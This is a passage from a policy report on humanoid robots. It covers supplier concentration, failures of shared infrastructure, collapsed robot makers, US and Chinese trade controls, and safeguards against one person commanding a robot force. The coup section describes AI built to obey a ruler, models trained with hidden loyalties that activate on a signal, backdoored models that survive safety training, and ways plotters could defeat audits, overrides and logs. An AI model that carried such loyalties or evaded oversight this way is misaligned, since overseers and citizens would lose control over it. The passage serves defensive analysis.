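A worldwide index of units sold is also a poor guide to how a failure would affect a particular town. Most humanoids still go into entertainment, research and data collection, where a failure does little harm. A regulator should calculate the index from robot hours in one service and area. If one company operates all the robots in a town's care homes, the index for that service is 10,000, even if hundreds of companies make humanoids.

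The same formula can measure concentration by country. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China accounted for 97% of humanoid shipments in the first three quarters of 2026, which gives an index of at least 9,409, close to a monopoly. *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (CBS News, 2026) puts the share at roughly 85%, which would still give an index of more than 7,200.

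### Why counting firms misleads

Suppose three operators deliver medicines in a city, and each is out of action 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, all three are down together 0.0001% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or 32 seconds a year.

If all three operators rely on the same cloud service, and it is down 0.5% of the time, they all fail whenever it does. The city then has no deliveries for at least 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many robots because they share something. It makes a total stoppage 5,000 times as frequent as in the first calculation, and adding ten more operators on the same cloud wouldn't prevent these stoppages.

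| Arrangement | All three down | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent operators | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
| All three on one cloud | 0.5% | 44 hours |
| Two on one cloud, the third on another | 0.005% | 26 minutes |

The last row assumes that each operator's 1% already includes its cloud's outages. Moving just one operator to a different cloud removes nearly all of the danger, so a city doesn't need to make every company use different technology.

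On 20 October 2025, a fault in an Amazon cloud region in Virginia disrupted otherwise unrelated banks, games and messaging apps, and left some internet-connected beds stuck at the wrong temperature. A lost cloud connection may also explain the Wuhan stoppage.

Robots can share a weakness even if they don't use the same cloud service. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes flaws that security researchers found in the Bluetooth connection of four Unitree models, two humanoid and two four-legged. An attacker could take full control of a robot, which could then spread the attack to others nearby. Owners who chose different Unitree models could therefore have lost control of them all in the same attack.

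Operators may not know what infrastructure they share, because their suppliers' suppliers can rent the same data centre. A regulator can detect some of these shared dependencies by recording when each operator's outages start and end and checking how often they overlap. If each operator is down 1% of the time and a tenth of that downtime affects all of them at once, the city loses every robot for about nine hours a year, whatever the cause. A few years of records may not include a rare disaster, so the regulator should also ask each operator which cloud region, mobile network and base model it uses.

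### What happened to owners when robot makers failed

Embodied, a Californian company, sold Moxie, a $799 talking robot for young children. In December 2024, the company announced it was closing because an expected investment had fallen through. Moxie needed cloud servers to hold a conversation, so it would stop talking once the company could no longer pay for them. Embodied couldn't promise refunds, and it gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

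Before the servers closed, Embodied released OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner run the robot from a home computer. This helped owners who heard about it in time and knew how to install it. However, OpenMoxie still relied on a language model from OpenAI, and each owner needed an OpenAI account to use it. These owners now depended on a much larger company instead of a small one, but this was worthwhile because the toy would otherwise have stopped working.

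The failure of iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, did much less damage. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and passed to Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots and had become its main lender. The app kept working, and most Roombas can clean without it at the press of a button. Amazon had tried to buy iRobot but gave up in January 2024 after the European Commission raised competition objections. Those objections were reasonable, since Amazon also sells rival vacuum cleaners on its website, but the Commission could not choose who would buy iRobot instead.

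A supplier's promise to keep its servers running isn't enough. Neato's German parent company, Vorwerk, closed the vacuum cleaner business in 2023 and said that the cloud service would continue for at least five years, but in 2025 it announced that it was shutting the service down.

A humanoid whose maker goes out of business would be a more serious problem than any of these, because it could still move. NEO's onboard model would keep working without 1X's servers, but nobody would fix its security holes or a fault that made it walk into people. The company legally responsible for it might no longer exist. A regulator should therefore require a failing manufacturer to send a final update limiting the robot to low speed and light loads until another company takes responsibility for it.

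### Robots that other companies can run and repair

The most direct protection is a robot that works without the cloud, as NEO's movement model does. Such a robot needs a more expensive computer and has a shorter battery life, and its small onboard language model understands less than a large one in a data centre. A buyer can test whether a robot works offline by disconnecting it for a week and recording what stops working. A robot that needs the internet only to log in still leaves the buyer dependent, because it is unusable if nobody can log in.

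Open interfaces let one program direct robots of several brands. German car makers and machinery companies developed VDA 5050, a standard for messages between driverless factory vehicles and the software that directs them. A factory that uses it can add a second brand without buying a second control system. But a common standard covers only what most vehicles can do, so a special feature may need a private extension. A fault in the shared control software also stops vehicles of every brand. For humanoids, a first standard should cover stopping, location, battery level and faults, which are much simpler to standardize than instructions for housework.

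Data portability means a user can take the robot's data to another supplier. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products the right to obtain the data their use generates and have the manufacturer pass it to a company of their choice. The Act also makes it easier to switch cloud providers. The right to data covers mainly raw data and data prepared for use, and manufacturers can keep what they have inferred from it. A warehouse could take its robots' routes and fault records to a new supplier, but probably not the model that learned from them. Users also may not use the data to build a competing robot. In a home, portability reduces privacy because a second company receives recordings of the family and its visitors.

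Repair rights matter for robots because motors and joints wear out long before the whole machine needs replacing. The EU's repair directive of 2024 requires manufacturers of listed products, such as washing machines and phones, to offer repairs at a reasonable price after the guarantee ends. Humanoids aren't listed, and adding them would oblige manufacturers to keep parts and manuals available for years, at a cost they would pass on to buyers. Manufacturers have a fair objection about safety, since a careless repairer could disable the part that limits an arm's force. The law could require a force test after any repair to the arm and let manufacturers lock the force-limiting part, while leaving the rest of the robot open to independent workshops.

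### Escrow and step-in rights

A company that can't see a supplier's source code can ask for software escrow. The supplier deposits the code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the company if the supplier goes out of business or stops supporting the product. Companies have used escrow for business software for decades, and the fee is small compared with the price of a robot fleet.

To keep a robot running, the escrow deposit must include the source code, the trained model, the tools that turn the code into an update, and the digital keys that make the robot accept it. A thief who has the keys can send commands to every robot, so two agents should each hold half of a key. The buyer should also have the escrow agent rebuild the software once a year and install it on a real robot. Otherwise, a missing file could go unnoticed until the buyer needs it.

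Step-in rights let another party take over a service when its operator fails. The British government has used such powers on the railways several times. In 2018, it took over the trains between London and Edinburgh from a franchise that had lost too much money. The trains kept running, mostly with the same staff. A robot fleet would be harder to take over, because the new operator would need the software and the remote supervisors as well as the machines.

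ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, offers a closer model. It requires the companies that run new domain endings such as .wed to deposit copies of their data every day or week, and to arrange funds in advance to keep basic services running for a time after a failure. If a company stops performing a critical function, ICANN can hand the job to an emergency operator it has already chosen, as it first did in 2017 for .wed.

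A similar reserve for home robots needn't cost much. If we assume that servers cost $5 a month per robot, three years of service would cost $180, less than 1% of NEO's $20,000 price. A trustee should hold the money, since creditors could otherwise claim it. The contract should also name a trigger for using the money that anyone can observe, such as 48 hours without service, because American courts often refuse to enforce clauses triggered merely by a bankruptcy filing.

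Three years of service would give the owner of a home robot time to find another supplier. A hospital would need somebody to take over within hours, so its contract should name the replacement and cover the cost of a yearly rehearsal. Neither arrangement protects against an outage that also affects the replacement.

### Second suppliers and limits on fleet share

Public buyers can pay for a second supplier from the start. In 2014, NASA hired Boeing for up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX for up to $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the space station. Hiring one company would have been cheaper, but when Boeing's capsule developed faults in orbit in 2024, NASA decided to bring its two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. A city that buys robots for its care homes could award 70% of the work to the best bidder and 30% to the next best, provided the two don't rely on the same AI model or cloud provider.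 The city would pay somewhat more, and its staff would have to learn two systems.

A regulator can also limit each operator's share of a fleet. In 2020, Paris licensed three rental scooter companies to run 5,000 scooters each. The limit protected the city against the failure of one company but not against a change of policy, and all three withdrew their scooters in 2023 after residents voted against rentals.

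For robots, the limit should follow from how much of the service people can't do without:

Largest safe share = 100% − the share of robots that essential work requires

If a hospital district needs 70% of its usual robot hours to get urgent medicines to the wards, no operator should provide more than 30%, so that the district can manage if any one of them fails. That means it needs at least four operators. The same limit should apply to any AI model or cloud service the robots rely on. Porters who can still do the job by hand reduce the robot hours the district needs, and may be cheaper than a fourth operator. But the porters have to practise, and a hospital under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut the porters because the robots have been reliable.

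### The case for a few large suppliers

This diversity has safety drawbacks and is more expensive. A fleet of 10,000 identical robots takes 10 months to collect the 30 million operating hours needed to show a low injury rate. If ten companies each run 1,000 robots with their own software, each company needs more than eight years. Large fleets also share supervisors more efficiently, and a big company can pay for better engineers and more insurance.

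Robots also become cheaper to make as a factory makes more of them. If the cost of a robot falls by 20% every time total output doubles, which isn't unusual in manufacturing, a company that has made half as many robots as its rival spends 25% more to make each one. Customers who insist on many suppliers would pay part of that difference.

Companies can pool records of accidents and near misses without merging, which weakens the safety argument for relying on one supplier. If one manufacturer discovers that its robots mistake closed glass doors for open ones, the others can test theirs the next day. Pooling can't replace hours of operation on each company's own software, though, so using several suppliers still has some safety disadvantage.

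Each extra supplier also adds much less benefit than the one before. A service with one operator that is down 1% of the time stops for 88 hours a year. Adding a second, independent operator with enough spare capacity to do all the work reduces that to 53 minutes, and a third saves less than an hour more. Two or three suppliers are therefore enough for most services if they share little, and a law that tried to create ten would lose more in safety data than it gained in reliability. A restaurant that uses robots to clear tables needs only one supplier, since waiters can do the work if the robots stop.

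### The American bar on new foreign robots

Governments worry most about dependence on one country. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises equipment that emits radio signals, added foreign-produced advanced robots to its Covered List of security threats. New models on the list can't get the authorisation needed to import, market or sell them. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) says the robots were added because foreign suppliers could disrupt the American economy and because somebody could spy on people through the robots or take control of the machines remotely. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) mentions a case in which one intruder remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes.

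The measure applies to every foreign country and to most mobile ground robots that weigh over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and have a sensor, a data connection and software that controls them. It covers robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers as well as humanoids and four-legged robots, although news reports presented it as a ban on Chinese humanoids. It excludes road vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

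A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026). The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Robots from American companies can also count as foreign, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*.

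Models that already had authorisation can stay on sale, and owners can keep using their robots. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) notes that the FCC could still revoke those authorisations. Until at least 1 January 2029, a waiver lets manufacturers send updates that fix security holes or keep the robots compatible with other systems. Without an extension, American owners could be left with robots that nobody is allowed to patch, which would make the robots easier to hack. In November, the FCC allowed a hardware change to an older robot for the first time, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

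The Department of War can exempt a robot or a whole class of robots. Applicants must disclose their owners and suppliers and present a plan to move production to the United States. The first exemptions, in September, went to the Swedish mower company Husqvarna and to ANSCER, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. These don't expire as long as each company keeps to its plan, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026). By late October, four American companies and a South Korean one had also received exemptions, but no Chinese company had, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026).

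The measure does reduce one danger, because fewer new robots in the United States will take their updates from companies that the Chinese government could pressure. The immediate effect is small because Chinese robots in America are used almost solely in entertainment and research, according to Semafor. Researchers will be affected most, since American developers of robot AI rely heavily on Chinese machines, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026), and Unitree's G1 costs about a tenth as much as a Figure 03.

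It is much less clear that the bar makes American buyers less dependent overall. Korea JoongAng Daily predicts that Boston Dynamics, Tesla and Figure will gain, and Semafor reports that American manufacturers lobbied for action. A hospital that could have chosen among a dozen foreign humanoids may soon have only three or four domestic ones to choose from. The content rule also measures the cost of parts, but dependence comes from parts that no one else can supply. A robot with 90% American parts by cost still can't ship without its one foreign gearbox. A better test would measure how many months the manufacturer needs to replace each critical part.

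The US ban on new humanoid robot imports may also make Europe more dependent on Chinese suppliers. An Omdia analyst expects many Chinese companies to concentrate on Europe instead, according to Humanoid Guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*. European buyers would get cheaper robots, but without rules on second suppliers, Chinese companies would supply a larger share of them.

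### China's export licences

On 30 November 2026, China announced its own export controls. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence to sell certain legged robots abroad. The government justifies this by citing the robots' military uses in reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The commerce ministry says it will approve applications that meet the rules.

A legged robot needs a licence if it passes any one of several thresholds. Global Times (2026) lists them, and the main ones are these:

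| | Legged robots | Robots with both legs and wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with batteries | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Obstacle height | 30 cm | 80 cm |

China's export controls also cover robots that work in extreme heat or cold, and certain powerful joints for controlled robots. But one-legged and two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be assembled into a controlled machine. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times says China will curb two-legged machines, but Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* and Global Times both say finished two-legged humanoids are broadly exempt. The latter two accounts are more convincing because they describe the wording of the exemption.

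The exemption covers the robot's body, but much of its technology remains under export control. China requires licences for four kinds of software designed for any type of legged robot, including operating systems and model-training systems, and for ten kinds of technology, such as dexterous hands and navigation. These controls also apply to the software and technology of exempt humanoids, according to UA.News' *China to impose export controls on some robots*. A German company can therefore buy a finished Chinese humanoid without a licence, but its Chinese supplier may need one to help it build a similar robot in Germany.

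This makes other countries more dependent on China, because the finished product stays easy to buy while the knowledge needed to replace it becomes harder to get. It also lets the Chinese government pressure foreign buyers by delaying licences, as it has done with rare earths, the metals that many electric motors need. The government's stated reason is credible for some items, since a fast four-legged robot that climbs rubble has obvious military uses, but much less so for a system for training household robots.

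China's export controls on robots may turn out to be mild. Analysts quoted in Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* say that many of Unitree's four-legged robots are too small and light to need a licence, and that some manufacturers may move production abroad to avoid the rules. This would spread production across more countries, the opposite of what the controls seem meant to achieve. But a manufacturer that moved would probably need a licence to take its software along.

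The software rules also make it harder to protect buyers if a manufacturer fails. A Chinese company may need a licence before it can deposit its humanoid's operating system with an escrow agent in Frankfurt, and it is unclear whether an ordinary update to a robot already abroad counts as an export. A foreign buyer should settle both points in the contract before paying, and keep enough spare joints and batteries to run the fleet while it switches to a supplier in another country.

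## Preventing one person or group from commanding a robot force

Buying robots from several suppliers protects a country if one supplier fails, but it does not change who commands the robots. An army could buy from five manufacturers in five countries and still let one office command every robot.

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Civil servants ignored the new government, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed after four days. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and that coup failed on its third day. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament, but their commander later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag the lawmakers out. Within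 hours, the lawmakers voted to lift martial law.

The law review article *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) points out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse to take part. Other workers can resist by striking, because a coup brings the plotters less if the economy stops. Robots could remove both checks if they obey whoever holds the controls, since robots in ports, power stations and hospital stores would have no reason to join a strike.

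### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. It focuses mainly on future AI that does military, political and technical work better than people.

One way a leader could gain sole command of a robot force is by having it openly built to obey them. A president could argue that robot soldiers must follow the commander-in-chief, as human soldiers do, and that a rival country is automating faster. Robots could then replace soldiers and police one unit at a time, with each step saving money or lives. Once there were enough robots, the president could cancel an election and order them to clear the streets. The robots would comply without being hacked, because their specification requires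 them to obey the president.

Systems can also have hidden loyalties. Someone at the developer could train a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. The army might find nothing in its own checks and install the model in thousands of robots, which would turn on the government at a chosen signal. Many engineers now work on such a model, and one of them might notice. Davidson and his colleagues worry that this protection will fade once AI does most of the development, because fewer people would need to know about the plot and each model could build the same loyalty into its successor.

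A few executives or officials could seize power without having any robots at the start. They could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, influence the public and break into other people's software. Their lead could grow until they were able to take over institutions or other people's robots.

### How far robots can replace soldiers and police

Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that armies did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat. Weapons that select their own targets exist, mostly in narrow roles. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) lists air defences that shoot down missiles, robotic sentries on the border between the Koreas, and munitions that circle over an area looking for a target. Neither these weapons nor a humanoid robot that fails at nearly half its household chores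 could search a house or arrest a minister.

However, robots could weaken the check on rulers well before they match soldiers. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a five-level scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, for how people and machines share the decision to attack. The last column shows what someone who objects to an attack would have to do.

| Level | The person's part | How an objector prevents the attack |
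|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Does nothing |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Does nothing |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Does nothing |
| 4 | Watches, and can abort | Has to act before the weapon fires |
| 5 | Sets the goals before the mission | Can't, once the mission has started |

Human control drops most between levels 3 and 4, because at level 4 an attack goes ahead unless someone stops it, rather than only if someone approves it. Amoroso and Tamburrini also warn that supervision at level 4 may become a formality as weapons decide faster than people can react. Outsiders often can't tell which level an army uses. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

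A robot force still needs people for maintenance and supply, but perhaps too few to stop one person from controlling it. Suppose a ruler needs 3,000 police on a city's streets at all hours. With shifts, leave and sickness, each post takes about five officers, so the force has 15,000. If robots could do the job but had to charge for two hours after every two hours of work, the city would need 6,000 of them. One supervisor for every 60 robots on the street means 50 on duty at a time, which takes a staff of 250. One technician for every 30 robots adds 200, for a total of 450 people, or 3% of the human force. A ruler who could trust only that share of the officers would have far too few to police the city without robots, but enough to run the robot force.

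These numbers are invented, and they leave out the people who make spare parts and generate electricity. Those people could strike, but the robots would keep working for a while without technicians. If each robot needs a repair every 30 days on average, the share still working after *t* days without repairs is e^(−t/30). That is 88% after four days, the length of the Kapp Putsch, and 37% after a month, by which time the new ruler may have found other technicians. Cutting the power would be much quicker, since robots with two-hour batteries would stop the same day unless their depots had generators. A country that wants to keep this check should therefore leave the depots' power supply to a civilian body outside the robots' chain of command.

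### What existing law does about command

Military law already requires soldiers to refuse some orders. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine an American president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Lawyers dispute whether the president could later be prosecuted, but a soldier would have had a duty to disobey the order either way. The agents in the story have no such duty, and nobody can imprison them.

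Victims may also lose their legal remedy. In another of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently impairs the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages under federal civil rights law. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a legal person, the state is immune and the medical staff believed the note.

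Rules on the weapons themselves offer little protection against a country's own leader. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, as Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, allowed human-supervised weapons to defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, provided they didn't select people as targets. The department revised the directive in 2023. Because it is internal policy, the officials it restrains can rewrite it. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its Machinery Regulation also has a military exemption. A warehouse robot may therefore face stricter European rules on supervision than an armed robot.

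International talks on autonomous weapons had produced no binding treaty by the end of 2026. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November by giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had already agreed on possible elements. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and all 128 parties have to agree, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and reminded governments that in a UN committee the month before, 163 states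 had called for negotiations. Even a strong treaty might do little to prevent coups, because it would probably regulate how people control each weapon, and a ruler with 10,000 loyal robots could comply with that.

### Whether machines could be a better check than people

A sceptic can reply that human refusal was never a dependable safeguard, which is a better argument than saying today's robots are clumsy, since they are improving. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order. Most dictators have found enough people willing to shoot. Engineers could design a robot to refuse such orders, test it in advance and copy the result into every unit. O'Keefe and his co-authors observe that there will always be bad people, but nobody has to build or deploy a bad AI agent.

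Using AI to seize power would also be risky for the plotters. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time. A careful dictator might prefer human soldiers because their motives are more familiar.

Robots can be built to refuse orders, so they need not make coups easier. But this safeguard works only if someone other than the ruler decides, and continues to decide, what the robots will refuse. Soldiers refuse orders for different reasons, which no one could remove overnight, whereas a single software update could remove the same refusal from every robot. Much therefore depends on who can issue that update. A coup by robots looks unlikely in the next few years because the machines can't yet do the work, but governments will sign the first large contracts before they can. Safeguards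 are easiest to adopt while the force is small and nobody's power depends on it.

### Approval by several offices, and split keys

O'Keefe and his co-authors don't rule out governments keeping AI out of such roles, but they doubt this would last, because citizens gain from better services and foreign rivals may use AI anyway. The alternative is to make it hard for whoever commands the robots to abuse that power.

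A law could require several independent offices to approve any large or forceful deployment, such as more than 100 robots in one city or any armed robot near the public. The offices might include the defence ministry, a court and a parliamentary committee that the opposition chairs. Suppose each office would approve 10% of unlawful orders, and would approve 90% of lawful ones within ten minutes.

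| Approvals required | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order goes through in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of five offices is safer and more dependable than trusting one office, provided the offices decide independently. A president who can dismiss three of the five officeholders can get an unlawful order approved. Plotters could also evade a limit on group size by sending out ten groups of 99 robots, so the limit has to apply to the total number of robots in a city.

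A general can ignore a law requiring several institutions to approve a deployment if the robots obey him anyway. Split command keys build this requirement into the robot. Each institution holds its own cryptographic key, and a separate controller in the robot accepts a deployment order only with three valid digital signatures. Separate keys are safer than a single key divided into parts, because someone could copy the single key the first time its parts were combined. Updates to the controller's software should require the same signatures, since anyone who can replace the software can remove the check. Plotters might also threaten the key holders, so the holders should not all work in the same building.

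These checks slow the response to an emergency. A ten-minute delay is acceptable before sending robots to a riot, but too long if a missile will arrive in one minute. The offices could approve narrow defensive uses in advance, such as shooting at incoming missiles but never at people, and let each approval expire after a set period. An enemy could still paralyse the force by killing or cutting off three of the five key holders. Appointing deputies reduces that danger but adds people who could be bribed. Bystanders' stop buttons should work without any of these keys.

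### Separate suppliers and outside audits

If the army, the police and the parliament's guards use robots from different suppliers, one engineer with a hidden agenda can't corrupt all three. This safeguard fails if all three forces openly obey the same leader, or if the suppliers build on the same AI model. In an emergency, the forces may also struggle to share spare parts, maps or messages, and robots that don't recognise each other could attack their own side. Common message formats would help, but they should carry only positions and warnings, not orders to move.

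Outside auditors try to determine whom a system obeys and whether it would obey somebody else in unusual circumstances. The written rules are fairly easy to check, but hidden loyalties are much harder to detect because the circumstances that trigger them may never come up in a test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

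Auditors do better when they can examine a model's internal parameters and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams with this access found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. A defence ministry should therefore insist on the same access in the contract. Even so, three successes in a staged exercise are weak evidence that auditors would find a loyalty that a plotter had hidden carefully, because the teams knew they should be looking for something.

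An audit is useless if the robots run different software from the version the auditors saw, so the controller should check that the two match before every start. During a war, a full audit would delay an urgent software fix by weeks. A country could therefore allow emergency updates on a small share of the robots and audit the updates afterward.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and his co-authors propose "law-following AI", meaning AI agents designed to refuse unlawful orders and unlawful means of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get the person they act for into trouble. They argue that governments should be unable to use henchmen in sensitive roles, because fear of punishment restrains human officials but not machines. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of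 the proposal, traces it to the law of agency, under which people who act for others remain responsible for their own unlawful acts.

The proposal concerns AI agents that work on computers and treats robotics as a separate field. Judging whether an act is legal is likely to be harder for a robot, because it has to establish the facts itself. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades in law school exams, where an earlier model had earned nothing above a B, but exam questions supply the facts. A robot at a demonstration has to work out whether the object in somebody's hand is a gun, and its commander may have falsely told it that the crowd is an armed gang. Giving a robot false information is probably the easiest way to defeat this safeguard.

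A leader could also change the law by emergency decree, or appoint judges who approve the change. The designers have to decide in advance whose reading of the law counts, and the workshop's participants asked whether such a machine should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Some harmful deployments may also be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may fail when machines do something on a huge scale that is harmless on a small one. For example, 50 robots outside every polling station in opposition districts could keep voters at home, even though one police officer outside a polling station is normal.

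In an emergency, the main drawback of robots that refuse unlawful orders is that they will also refuse some lawful ones. Suppose a robot refuses 99% of unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones, and one order in 10,000 is unlawful. The robot will make about 100 wrong refusals for every correct one. Commanders will demand an override, and a plotter's first step would be to use it. An override should therefore require approval from someone outside the chain of command.

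A short list of orders that robots must always refuse would work better than having them judge whether each order is legal. Robots could refuse to enter the parliament without its speaker's consent, to detain legislators or judges, or to surround a polling station. They can check most of these conditions using a map and signed consent, without relying on the commander's account of the situation. Plotters could still defeat the list by changing it in a software update or by giving the robots false location data. The list would also delay a real rescue at the parliament, unless a deputy could be reached at any hour to consent on the speaker's behalf.

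### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Robots should record each order, who gave it and who approved it. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, and the operator can publish the latest fingerprint every day. If someone later deletes or alters an entry, the fingerprints will no longer match. Publishing them does not have to reveal where the robots are, because outsiders can't reconstruct an entry from its fingerprint. A parliamentary committee could read the full entries immediately, and the public could read them after 90 days.

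Logging takes almost no time in an emergency, so it is the least burdensome of these safeguards. But a plotter can easily evade it by giving orders through a channel the log doesn't cover, or ignore it if they expect to be in power before anybody reads it. It is mainly useful against gradual abuse, such as a ministry moving a few more robots to the capital each month.

### Police robots as a practical case

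Legislators can try out these safeguards on police robots, which are still few and mostly unarmed. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, recommends that American lawmakers list exactly what the police may use robots for, instead of leaving this to each department. A department that bought a robot to defuse bombs would then need new permission before sending it to watch a protest.

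People would decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with the public, though it could avoid obstacles by itself. The system would log their commands automatically. For every deployment, the department would record the purpose, the kind of incident, the data collected and the outcome, including any arrest, and disclose this to oversight bodies, policymakers or the public. State attorneys general or inspectors general could carry out routine audits. Anyone who talks to a member of the public through a robot would first have to give their name and department. This rule is important because it keeps a named person involved who can be ashamed of what the robot is doing.

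Police departments would normally announce in advance where they will send patrol robots and why. The Policing Project suggests an exception when a department documents significant reasons for secrecy. The exception is reasonable for a stakeout, but a police chief who wanted to surround a city council with robots could easily write such a document. The exception should therefore require a judge's approval, and the location should become public after a few days.

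The Policing Project also calls for a moratorium on robots that use force against people, including robots with weapons that aren't meant to kill. In 2016, police in Dallas used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman who had shot several officers. American police have not killed anyone with a robot since. Supporters of armed robots argue that one could end a shooting without risking an officer's life, and that a robot with a less-lethal weapon might save the suspect's life too. Opponents expect police to use force more readily against someone they see only on a screen, and worry that the robots could be hacked or misfire. In 2022, San Francisco's legislators voted to let police kill with robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later.

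People would die because of the moratorium if a case like Dallas arose and police had no other way to stop the gunman. Such cases seem to be rare, and the Dallas police improvised their weapon, so a future department could do the same and defend itself in court afterwards. A permanent stock of armed robots, however, would be available to every future police chief. The moratorium is the better choice until a police force can show that split approval and outside audits work.

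Unarmed robots could still help in a coup by blocking doors. The Policing Project would also forbid police robots to touch people without consent or obstruct their movement, except to rescue them or keep them away from a hazard. This rule may matter as much for preventing coups as the one on weapons. The exception needs an outside check too, because plotters could use it to block access to a parliament building by calling the building a hazard.

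One recommendation would require vendors to be able to disable robots that a police department uses unlawfully. This creates a new danger, because a vendor might disable a city's police robots in a dispute over an unpaid bill, or a hacker might gain the same ability. Vendors should need a court order before disabling a robot, and a disabled robot should keep its remote camera and lights working if officers are relying on them at that moment.

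## What robots and their supervision cost and earn, and who gains

Supervisors, audits, split keys and second suppliers all cost money, and some safety rules keep useful robots idle for months. Whether a rule is worth the expense and delay depends on how much money robots bring in and who receives it. Nearly all the measurements come from industrial arms, because there are still too few advanced robots to show up in national statistics.

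### What industrial robots did for output

In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Productive industries can afford more robots, so it is hard to tell whether robots raise productivity or higher productivity leads industries to buy robots. They therefore predicted each industry's robot use from the share of its 1980 working hours spent on jobs robots could later do, such as welding. According to IZA's *Robots at work*, productivity in industries with many such jobs had not been growing faster than in others before they adopted robots, which makes the comparison more credible.

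Graetz and Michaels found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour worked and lowered prices. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it shrank.

At that rate, a rule that delayed all robots by one year would cost an economy that produces $1 trillion a year roughly $3.6 billion annually for as long as it stayed a year behind. A rule that delayed only humanoids would cost far less, because there are so few of them.

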